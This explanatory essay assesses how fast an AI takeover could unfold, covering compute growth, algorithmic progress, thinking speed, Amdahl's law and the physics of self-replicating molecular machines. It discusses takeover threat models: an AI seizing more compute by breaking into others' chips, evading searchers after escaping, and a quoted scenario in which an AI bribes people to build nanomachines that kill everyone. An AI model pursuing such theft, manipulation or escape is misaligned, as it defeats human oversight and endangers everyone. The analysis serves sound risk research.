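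The fastest way to improve computing hardware would be to design a better chip that existing factories could make. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors for each calculation as the arithmetic alone requires, so a more specialised chip might be up to ten times faster without new manufacturing technology. If output has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about six weeks' production of chips ten times faster would match the combined power of every AI chip already in use. Memory might prevent the new chips from reaching that speed, and the factory would need months to prepare. Its managers and customers would also know about the chips, though they might welcome them. Improvements of hundreds or thousands of times would need smaller transistors, lower voltages or an entirely different technology, and probably new factories too.

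*The Industrial Explosion* gives a reason to expect faster growth. Before anyone built fully automated factories, AI could direct human workers so well that their output approached or exceeded that of today's best workers. That might considerably shorten the time needed to build power stations and chip plants. But it would rely on millions of people following the AI's instructions, and the gains would stop once those people were working as efficiently as they could.

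An AI system that needed more computing power within days would do better to steal it than to invent new hardware. By early 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A system running on 1 per cent of them could increase its computing power up to 100-fold by breaking into the rest. The chips' owners could still cut the power if they noticed in time.

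## How much better algorithms could become, and what speed would buy

If computing ever speeds up suddenly, the cause will probably be software, because an AI system that found a better algorithm could use it at once on the machines it already had. A method that halved the computation needed to run AI would be like doubling the world's stock of AI chips overnight. Nobody would have to build a factory or wait for chips, and there would be no deliveries to notice.

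A better way to run an existing model helps immediately, but a better way to train models would still take time to help, because somebody has to train a new one first, which can take months for the largest. Testing also causes delay, because researchers have to try most new ideas on real chips, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones.

Better algorithms have produced enormous speedups before. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. That algorithmic gain is only about a doubling every year for 15 years, though, and many other algorithms have improved much less. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), researchers improved 34 per cent of the known families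 of algorithms in the 1970s, but a smaller share in later decades. They may have already made the easy discoveries, and some algorithms may have no room left for improvement.

### Measuring progress in AI

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls by a factor of about six each year. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

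They then assumed that a model's ability C is related to its training computation F by C = k ln F + b, where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. If extra computation helps less than the team assumed, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The first two generations imply progress of four- or fivefold a year, while the third implies 20-fold. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate to about ninefold.

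MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly the computing power needed to match an ability falls after someone first achieves it. Later developers know that the ability is achievable, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers, which researchers call distillation. Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main estimate.

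The lower MIRI figure is a median across several levels of ability, and the higher one is a weighted average. Progress at individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two wastefully trained models had inflated the results. The author removed both and got 16 and 44. The critic accepted that those models didn't explain the result, but still thought the method was too sensitive to small choices. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

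The choice of ability level can also distort such estimates. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an early model might have needed almost unlimited computation to pass a hard test, so a researcher who picks a hard test will attribute nearly all the improvement to better algorithms. Earlier studies mostly found slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold progress a year.

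The term "algorithmic progress" may be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data. An AI system couldn't get those gains just by rewriting its code, though it could perhaps write or select better data for its successor.

Models that need less computation to train don't always think faster, either. A Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed a Qwen2.5 model released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation. But the Qwen3 model cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers.

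Catch-up progress lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less computation, which matters if the fear is that many groups will be able to build dangerous systems. An AI system that leaps ahead of all others needs progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms alone would raise the ability of leading models by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when training computation also grows. At the slower rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take nearly two years.

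A takeover within weeks would therefore need research to go far faster than it has. Public test scores might not reveal such a speedup in time. In simulations, the team could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. The method works only if someone tests the new systems and publishes the scores.

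### From 3 times to 52 times on one task

AI systems have already become very good at one kind of software speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company gives each new Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

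This is an impressive improvement in less than a year, but it doesn't mean that AI can make computing in general 52 times faster. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code was, because Anthropic compares the models with that code rather than with the best version an expert team could write. Real training runs have less room for improvement because engineers have already spent years tuning them. Meta, for example, reported that it used about 40 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. Perfect tuning could have made that run at most 2.5 times faster without changing the calculation itself.

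Larger gains would have to come from a different calculation, and gains on a small model may not carry over to larger ones. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, while two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

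### What complexity theory permits

Mathematicians can prove that some tasks require a minimum number of steps. Any algorithm that sorts a million randomly ordered items by comparing them two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average. Standard methods already come close to that, so a superintelligence could hardly improve on them.

For other tasks, including the multiplication of large tables of numbers that AI depends on, there may be a lot of room for improvement. The ordinary way of multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications, while mathematicians have proven only that any method needs at least a few hundred million. Nobody has ruled out a method thousands of times faster, but more than 50 years of searching has produced only modest gains that work in practice.

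An AI system might also avoid much of this work by learning from less data. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman estimate in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a typical worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). At that rate, a person would need 500,000 years to take in a trillion tokens, and the largest models train on more than that. People show that it is possible to learn to reason from far less text, although they also learn through their senses and start with a brain shaped by evolution.

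Many problems in planning and design are harder to classify. Kent's speculative computers raised the question of whether P = NP. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n⁷. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. If the two classes differ, every algorithm for the hardest problems in NP becomes impractically slow on some large cases.

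Suppose a plan involves n yes-or-no decisions and the only way to find the best plan is to try every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra decision doubles the work. Since a million is about 2²⁰, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more decisions in the same time. The same speedup helps far more when the work grows as a power of n, such as n².

| How the cost grows with size n | What a million-fold speedup allows |
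|---|---|
| n | A problem 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | A problem 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | A problem 100 times larger |
| n⁷ | A problem about 7 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | About 20 more variables |

The n⁷ row is realistic, because the cost of one accurate method for simulating molecules grows that way.

Quantum computers would make only a modest difference. Grover's algorithm can search without clues in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, and mathematicians have proved that no quantum method for this kind of search can do much better. This reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2 to the power of n/2, so a million-fold speedup would let a computer handle 40 more variables instead of 20.

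These limits apply to the worst cases, and typical cases are often much easier. Finding the shortest route through many points is a hard problem, but in 2006 a team found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one existed. Their program used the layout of the points to rule out almost all the possible routes without trying them. Engineers also routinely check chip designs by solving problems with hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no variables. An attacker rarely needs the best possible plan, just as Deep Blue did not need to play perfect chess to beat Kasparov.

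Cryptography is the main exception, because its designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases. A common kind of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Suppose all the world's AI chips could test 1.5 × 10²² keys a second, a generous figure that assumes each test takes only one operation. Trying every key would still take them about 700 million years. A million-fold speedup would cut that to about 700 years, but doubling the length of the key would make the search infeasible again. An AI system would do better to look for a flaw in the encryption method or steal the key.

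### Thinking 10,000 times faster than people

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. Transistors can switch at least a billion times a second, whereas even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second. Even if a machine needed 1,000 sequential transistor operations to do the work of one firing, it could do the work of a million firings a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

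They are estimating speed, which depends on how many steps have to happen in sequence, since a machine can use any number of transistors in parallel. They don't claim that 1,000 transistors could simulate a neuron. They present the calculation as a guide to what is possible in principle, but *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement, makes the stronger claim that superintelligences would likely be able to think at least this fast on existing hardware.

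Ege Erdil objects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that clock speed is a poor measure of thinking speed. He would rather compare the total computation AI systems use. Total computation determines how much thinking a system can do in a day, but how long one train of thought takes depends on the number of steps in sequence.

Today's language models can't come close to being 10,000 times faster than people, even at producing words. A model writes one token at a time, and each token passes through perhaps 100 layers of calculation, one after another. People speak at about 3 tokens a second. To be 10,000 times faster, a model would have to finish a token every 33 microseconds, which leaves a third of a microsecond for each layer. Large models run across many chips, and sending a message from one chip to another takes about a microsecond.

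Smaller speed advantages already exist. Some specialised chips produce more than 1,000 tokens a second, over 300 times the speed of speech. *LLMs can be faster* points out that AI could become much faster than people even if it never became much more intelligent. A commenter on Erdil's article estimated that special, very expensive hardware made with 2024 technology could run AI at up to a million times the speed of human thought. The commenter added that an AI system that had escaped onto ordinary machines would run much more slowly than the systems searching for it.

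Words per second is also a crude measure of thought. A model might need thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than either.

A machine as energy-efficient as Cannell's 10-watt brain would draw about 100 kilowatts if it ran 10,000 times faster. The same power could instead run 10,000 copies at human speed. The copies would be just as good at searching through old documents, but the single fast mind would be better at a long argument in which each step depends on the last. It could do 27 years of thinking in a day. However, if it asked a person a question and the answer took ten seconds, it would wait the equivalent of 28 hours.

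### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can be split among them. Similarly, if thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and an AI system does it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of physical work that nobody can speed up. An AI system that thinks ten times faster finishes in 1.9 years. One that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes in a year and eight hours. Even with unlimited thinking speed, the project takes a year, so it can never go more than ten times faster.

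Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reasoning. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times faster overall. But they argue that a clever enough thinker can also reduce the physical work. It might find the answer in old data, invent a quicker test, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because its scientists kept improving their methods and equipment. Most of the genome was sequenced in the project's last two years.

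This is the best objection to a fixed limit. If an AI system could cut the year of physical work in the example to a month, unlimited thinking speed would make the project 120 times faster instead of ten. But the genome scientists had to build and test their better equipment first, and some processes, such as the growth of living things, are hard to shorten.

Their other main example is Einstein's theory of gravity. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers could see that it was right before astronomers first tested it on new data, during the eclipse of 1919. The example is somewhat selective. Other theories have looked convincing until experiments refuted them, and roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail even though their developers had good reasons to think they would work. A superintelligence would presumably guess better, but nobody knows how much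 better it could do with the existing data.

Anthropic has reported smaller gains on broader tasks. Its best model made the small training program 52 times faster. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about 4 times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. This pattern is consistent with Amdahl's law, since the staff still had to choose projects, review results and wait for experiments. But the figures measure different things, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to the law.

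The limit is weakest when a project is almost entirely thinking. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software within weeks, and that fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it at once, whereas defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade people to install it. Speed would therefore help an AI system much more in a cyberattack than in an arms race that required new factories.

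For most technologies, nobody has worked out how much of the development work is physical. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how good AI systems might become, but not about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. The physical share matters because it limits how much faster thinking can speed up development. If 1 per cent of the work is physical, unlimited thinking speed could make development 100 times faster, but if half is physical, it could only make it twice as fast.

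### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence also has diminishing returns when plans stretch far into the future. Because the world is chaotic, even the best forecasts eventually become no better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI could be far better than a human at engineering, because people can test a bridge design before they build it, but it would have a much smaller advantage as a chief executive, because people can judge a ten-year strategy only after trying it.

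Barak and Edelman also think that an AI system with long-term goals would face humans helped by AI systems working as engineers, programmers and scientists, not the unaided humans people usually imagine. These helpers could be very capable at short tasks without having long-term goals. To win, the hostile system would need to be much better than the humans and their helpers combined at long-range strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least.

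As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. The chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that running a company depends on more than the reasoning the test measures. But executives of large companies scored higher than those of small ones, so reasoning may still help. Human scores are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

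One reader replied that an AI system needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. They don't need to show that, because a rare strategy is no use to a system that can't find it or can't tell that it will work. Another reader objected that scientists and engineers often have long-term goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for instance, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. This is a good objection because it suggests that skill at research and skill at long-range planning may be hard to separate.

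Steering also reduces the need for long-range predictions, as it did in pinball. Speed makes steering easier and can also shorten the plan. If an AI system could do in one year what would take people ten, it would have to anticipate only one year of elections, accidents and inventions. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger against a slow, secret campaign to gain political power than against an attack lasting a few weeks.

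Amdahl's law would also limit their alliance of people and AI helpers. If a helper could find the right response in a minute but a government took a week to approve it, a faster helper would make almost no difference. The government could respond sooner by letting its own AI systems act without approval, but then it would have to trust them.

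## Whether self-replicating molecular machines are physically possible

An AI system that thought faster would still depend on human chip factories and power stations, but one with molecular nanotechnology might not. Living cells show that some machines can build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Researchers still disagree about whether much stronger and more versatile machines are possible, more than 30 years after Eric Drexler published the most detailed case for them.

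### Three technologies with one name

Most of what people now call nanotechnology doesn't involve tiny machines. The US government defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. Carbon nanotubes and the mineral particles in some sunscreens fit this definition, but they are materials and can't build anything.

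Other researchers work with molecular machines made of protein or DNA. Cells are full of protein machines, and chemists can now fold DNA into shapes they design. These machines are soft and mostly work in water, where heat shakes them constantly and random motion brings their parts together.

Drexler proposes rigid machines that would work without liquid, pressing reactive molecules together at chosen points. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short review by a charity evaluator, separates two versions of the idea. In Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, tiny mobile "assemblers" would build things. In his later work, the machinery stays inside a factory, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, which receives simple chemicals and can make more factories. Drexler regards his analysis of the mobile version as less certain. The two versions also pose different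 dangers, because a factory that needs a supply of chemicals can't spread through a forest by itself.

### What living cells already do

A ribosome is a molecular machine that reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the order given. In a bacterium it can add about 20 a second, with roughly one mistake in every few thousand. Some proteins then make other materials, such as bone and wood. All known life depends on ribosomes, so physics allows machines that build things molecule by molecule.

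Machines that copy themselves exist too. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe algae as solar-powered, self-replicating factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Many strains double their numbers in 10 to 20 hours, and one recently developed strain does so in just over two hours.

Algae prove that self-replicating molecular machines are possible, but the proof covers only machines fairly similar to algae. Algae need water and the right nutrients, get eaten by other organisms, and can't make computer chips or steel beams. A takeover that relied on molecular machines to replace human industry would need much more versatile ones.

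### Why cells may be poor machines

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cells are far from the best machines physics allows, because evolution can only modify what already exists and mostly keeps changes that help immediately. In a giraffe, one nerve to the voice box runs about 15 feet, down the neck, around a large artery near the heart and back up. The route was direct in the giraffe's fish ancestors. Rerouting the nerve now would take several mutations together, none of which would help without the others.

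Even helpful mutations spread slowly. If a mutation improves reproduction by a fraction s, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would take about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but their formula gives 921.) Features that need several genes at once are even harder to evolve. If five useful genes each occur independently in 10 per cent of animals, only 1 animal in 100,000 will have all five.

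Their other argument is that an engineer could use stronger materials than protein. Strong bonds join the atoms along a protein's chain, but the chain mostly holds its folded shape through attractions at least ten times weaker, which they compare to static cling. Weak attractions suit evolution because a small mutation then often produces a slightly different protein that still works. An engineer wouldn't need designs to survive random mutations, and could use something like diamond, in which every carbon atom has four strong bonds.

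As an example of what might be possible, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1998 design by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell with a diamond or corundum oxygen tank. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. Nobody knows how to build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might not work.

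### Strong bonds and strong materials

The blogger bhauth disputes much of this in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument. One objection is that strong bonds don't guarantee a strong material. Most materials break where a crack or other flaw concentrates the load on a few bonds, so they fail at a small fraction of the force their bonds could bear together. In tests bhauth cites, 6-millimetre-wide strips of manufactured diamond broke at between 230 and 410 megapascals. Drexler's calculations allow for components that withstand more than 50,000 megapascals, at least 120 times as much. Evolution has also made some very strong materials, including spider silk, which can be stronger than steel of the same thickness, and wood fibres, which can be stronger than steel of the same weight.

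The objection is right about the diamond people can make today. It applies less to machines built with every atom in its planned place, since they would start with no cracks. One reader of the post pointed out that the right structure at a very small scale can bring a material close to the strength of its bonds, as in spider silk. Another reader doubted that great strength would matter much in a takeover, because a machine that consumed trees for energy could reach them from the ground.

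A more serious objection concerns chemistry. Yudkowsky had suggested that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, could perhaps make diamond if the right ones had evolved. But adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive molecular fragments, and bhauth argues that enzymes can't keep these stable for long enough. A carbon atom's fourth bond is especially hard to make, because many reactions that join carbon atoms rely on a temporary double bond, which an atom can't form if three of its bonds are already fixed. A reader who had proposed a way round this conceded that it would be very difficult. Bones instead contain calcium phosphate, because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them.

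The critics seem right that evolution has explored the chemistry of water and protein more thoroughly than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Machines that worked in a vacuum could perhaps use the reactive fragments that enzymes can't handle. But cells don't work in a vacuum, so their existence doesn't show that such machines are possible, and the argument that they are has to come from physics.

### Drexler's calculations

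Drexler makes that case in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid until they collide, and chemists rely on some parts of a molecule being more reactive than others. In what Drexler calls mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold a reactive molecule and push it against one chosen spot on the object being built. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecule would not touch anything else.

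Heat makes this difficult, since every machine vibrates. An arm's tip typically strays by √(kT/s), where k and T are as in Landauer's limit and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, while neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. If a miss means straying by more than 0.1 nanometres, this arm will miss less than once in a million attempts. An arm 100 times softer strays by 0.2 nanometres and will miss more often than not. This is why Drexler wants rigid machines, and why soft ones made of protein or DNA could not easily do the same job.

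Drexler calculated that each device could perform more than a million operations a second, and that a factory could make a one-kilogram object in under three hours. The devices would be fast because they are small. An arm that travels a millionth of the distance can make a million times as many trips in the same time. *Nanosystems* contains detailed designs for parts, and Yudkowsky and Soares show a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, but these are computer models.

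### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", according to an account of the dispute by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. Several atoms move during a chemical reaction, and Smalley assumed that a machine would need a finger to control each one. He argued that the fingers, which would also be made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them.

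The two men argued about this in letters that Chemical & Engineering News published together in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, because most atoms in a reacting molecule stay attached to their neighbours.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would need water. Living things can't make steel or silicon crystals, so he asked how a machine limited to the same chemistry could build a radio or a laser. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or water. Industry already makes diamond and semiconductors from gases, and he proposed to add control over where the molecules react.

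In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and he thought that only something like an enzyme, surrounding the molecules on all sides, could guide them along it. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably without one to be "very, very short".

Smalley's argument about fingers fails as a general objection, since ribosomes build proteins without them. He also exaggerated the need for water, as some enzymes work in other liquids. His last argument is much better, because a machine can put a molecule in exactly the right place and still get the wrong reaction. Even so, a machine might need only a few reactions. Ribosomes make every protein in the body by repeating one kind of reaction with about 20 building blocks. But proteins get much of their variety by folding in water,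 which a rigid machine couldn't rely on. Only experiments can show how many reactions would work and how reliably, and neither man had any to report.

### The National Research Council's verdict

The National Research Council reviewed the question at the request of the US Congress and reported in 2006. According to GiveWell, the report spent four pages on Drexler's proposals and identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what reactions such systems could perform, how fast and efficient they would be, or how many errors they would make. It recommended funding experiments to find out. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature, though GiveWell thinks its criticism was probably aimed at the mobile assemblers.

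The Council was more definite about self-assembly, in which parts join by themselves, as pieces of DNA do in a test tube. Its chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) explains that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a serious one grows with the number of parts. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a device with 1,000 parts will come out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts only about once in 22,000 attempts.

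Cells avoid this problem through proofreading and repair, which leave only about one mistake per billion letters of copied DNA. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reports that the Council saw biological systems working outside living cells as a model for future manufacturing. Errors therefore don't make complicated molecular machines impossible, but designers would have to include some form of inspection and repair, which would complicate the machines further.

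The experts GiveWell interviewed generally thought that some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that anyone could use soft machines to build hard ones.

### Moving single atoms

The most direct evidence comes from scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip across a surface and can push, lift or drop single atoms. In 1989, researchers at IBM spent about 22 hours using one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a metal surface, at a temperature close to absolute zero. The atoms only rested on the metal, so this was not chemistry in Drexler's sense.

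Later experiments made and broke strong bonds. In 2003, the year of the published letters, researchers at Osaka University used only the pressure of a tip to pull a single atom out of a silicon surface and put another back. This is a small example of the reactions in dispute between Smalley and Drexler, who disagreed about how many there are. In 2025 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported the reverse arrangement, in which specially made molecules on a silicon surface repeatedly removed hydrogen atoms from the tip. Because the researchers knew the structure of these molecules, they had better control over what reacted with what.

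In the most practical work, researchers place atoms inside silicon to make parts for quantum computers. They use a tip to remove hydrogen from chosen spots on a silicon surface, then let in a gas whose molecules stick only there. They control the position of each spot, but whether a phosphorus atom ends up in the crystal there depends partly on chance, and it does so about 70 per cent of the time. In 2024 researchers at University College London raised the success rate to about 97 per cent by using arsenic, although each atom took several minutes. In 2025 the company Silicon Quantum Computing described a working processor that used nine phosphorus atoms, in groups of four and five.

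Freitas estimates that a basic self-copying machine would need at least 70 million atoms. A probe that placed one atom a minute would take about 133 years to build it. If each placement succeeded 97 per cent of the time, a run of 100 atoms would be free of errors only about 5 per cent of the time. Ribosomes are much faster, adding about 20 amino acids a second, each with between 10 and 25 atoms. The probe experiments show that some mechanically controlled reactions are possible, but they fall far short of the speed and accuracy that Drexler calculated, and nobody seems to have built even a gear this way.

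### Ninety doublings

People fear self-replicating machines because repeated doubling quickly turns a small quantity into a large one. Suppose a device weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and the total mass of its descendants doubles every day.

| Days | Total mass if nothing limits growth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 picogram |
| 40 | 1.1 grams |
| 60 | 1.2 tonnes |
| 80 | 1.2 million tonnes |
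| 90 | 1.2 billion tonnes |

The last figure is more than a trillion kilograms, over twice the weight of all the people on Earth. For the first 40 days, all the machines together would fit in a teaspoon, and half of the final mass would appear on the last day.

The same calculation gives the wrong answer for bacteria. The fastest can double in about 20 minutes, so 90 doublings would take 30 hours, yet they have never buried the planet because they run out of food, poison their surroundings with waste, and die. Artificial replicators would have similar problems. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a real replicator would probably wear out or suffer damage after a limited number of copies. If more than half of the devices broke before copying themselves even once, the population would shrink.

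### Energy, materials and heat

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates how fast replicators could convert the living world into copies of themselves, a scenario known as "grey goo". Drexler told GiveWell that this could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design the machines to do it.

Energy is the most basic limit. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of such machines would take about 100 megajoules. The devices in the table would therefore need about 700 terawatts to double from 0.6 to 1.2 trillion kilograms in a day. That is roughly 35 times as much power as humanity uses. Sunlight at ground level averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. If the devices captured 10 per cent of it, they would need to cover an area somewhat larger than Africa.

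The devices couldn't keep doubling daily for long, because they would eventually shade one another. Freitas calculates that solar-powered devices covering the whole Earth could add about 140 million kilograms a second, however many there were. That is 12 trillion kilograms a day, so the daily doubling would stop at about day 94. The population would then grow by the same amount each day, but this slowdown would come too late to save anyone.

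Replicators could get energy faster by consuming plants and animals, which contain both fuel and carbon. But wood releases only 19 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so a replicator would have to burn more than 5 kilograms of wood for each kilogram of new machinery. Rock would be almost useless as a source of energy, because its natural radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while current designs need at least 100,000 watts. Fears that replicators would consume the planet are therefore much harder to justify than fears for the life on its surface.

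Some chemical elements would also run short. Freitas compared published designs for molecular machine parts with the human body, whose composition he treats as typical of living things. The parts are 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, compared with only 0.2 per cent for the body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take 19 to 41 times as long. A designer might avoid sulphur, but a replicator that built itself from air alone would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Finney (2000), in the mailing-list reply *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that this was possible, since most of the larger designs also use other elements.

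Waste heat might be the tightest limit on replicators that consumed living things. Freitas estimates that if replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds and had to keep the Earth's average temperature below 27°C, heat would begin to slow them down when they had converted only 0.001 per cent of the world's living matter. They would need about 20 months to convert all living matter while warming the Earth by only about 4°C.

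The 20-month figure is probably too long. It assumes that the replicators give off about 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas calculates that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10²³ joules. At the same rate of heating, releasing that much would take about four months. Drexler thinks that very efficient machines might waste only a thousandth as much energy, which would almost remove the limit set by heat. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

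Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas for the claim that replicators living on air and sunlight could black out the sky in less than three days while also consuming the biosphere. This combines two of his scenarios. In one, airborne devices block the sunlight after two days, but that figure ignores the time they need to spread around the world, and wind would take about three weeks to carry them from a single starting point. They would then need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. In the other, replicators consume the biosphere, which he thought would take about 20 months.

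In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that Freitas made his devices heavier than necessary by assuming that a single radiation strike would disable them. They conclude that the true minimum time for consuming the biosphere could be anywhere between three hours and thirty days, but give no calculation for either figure. Three hours would be hard to reconcile with the heat released. Releasing 10²³ joules that quickly would produce about 50 times the power the Earth receives from the Sun, and by Freitas's estimate the heat could raise the temperature of the replicators and their food by thousands of degrees.

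## Whether molecular machines could be designed and built quickly

Even if physics allows self-replicating machines much better than cells, an AI system could use them in a takeover only if it built them before people responded. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could build them that quickly. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, quotes a scenario he published in 2022. An AI system designs proteins, has outside laboratories make them, and bribes or persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds better machinery, which builds "diamondoid bacteria". The bacteria live on sunlight and air, spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike at the same time.

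For this to work, the system has to design working machines with few or no experiments, have them made, and finish before anyone notices. These requirements conflict. For example, extra experiments can make up for a poor design, but they take time and give people more chances to notice.

### Ten months with diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023) investigated how close anyone had come to building such machines by reviewing the published research and questioning a scientist who had tried. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped carbon molecules, while supporters of molecular nanotechnology use it for almost any very stiff material.

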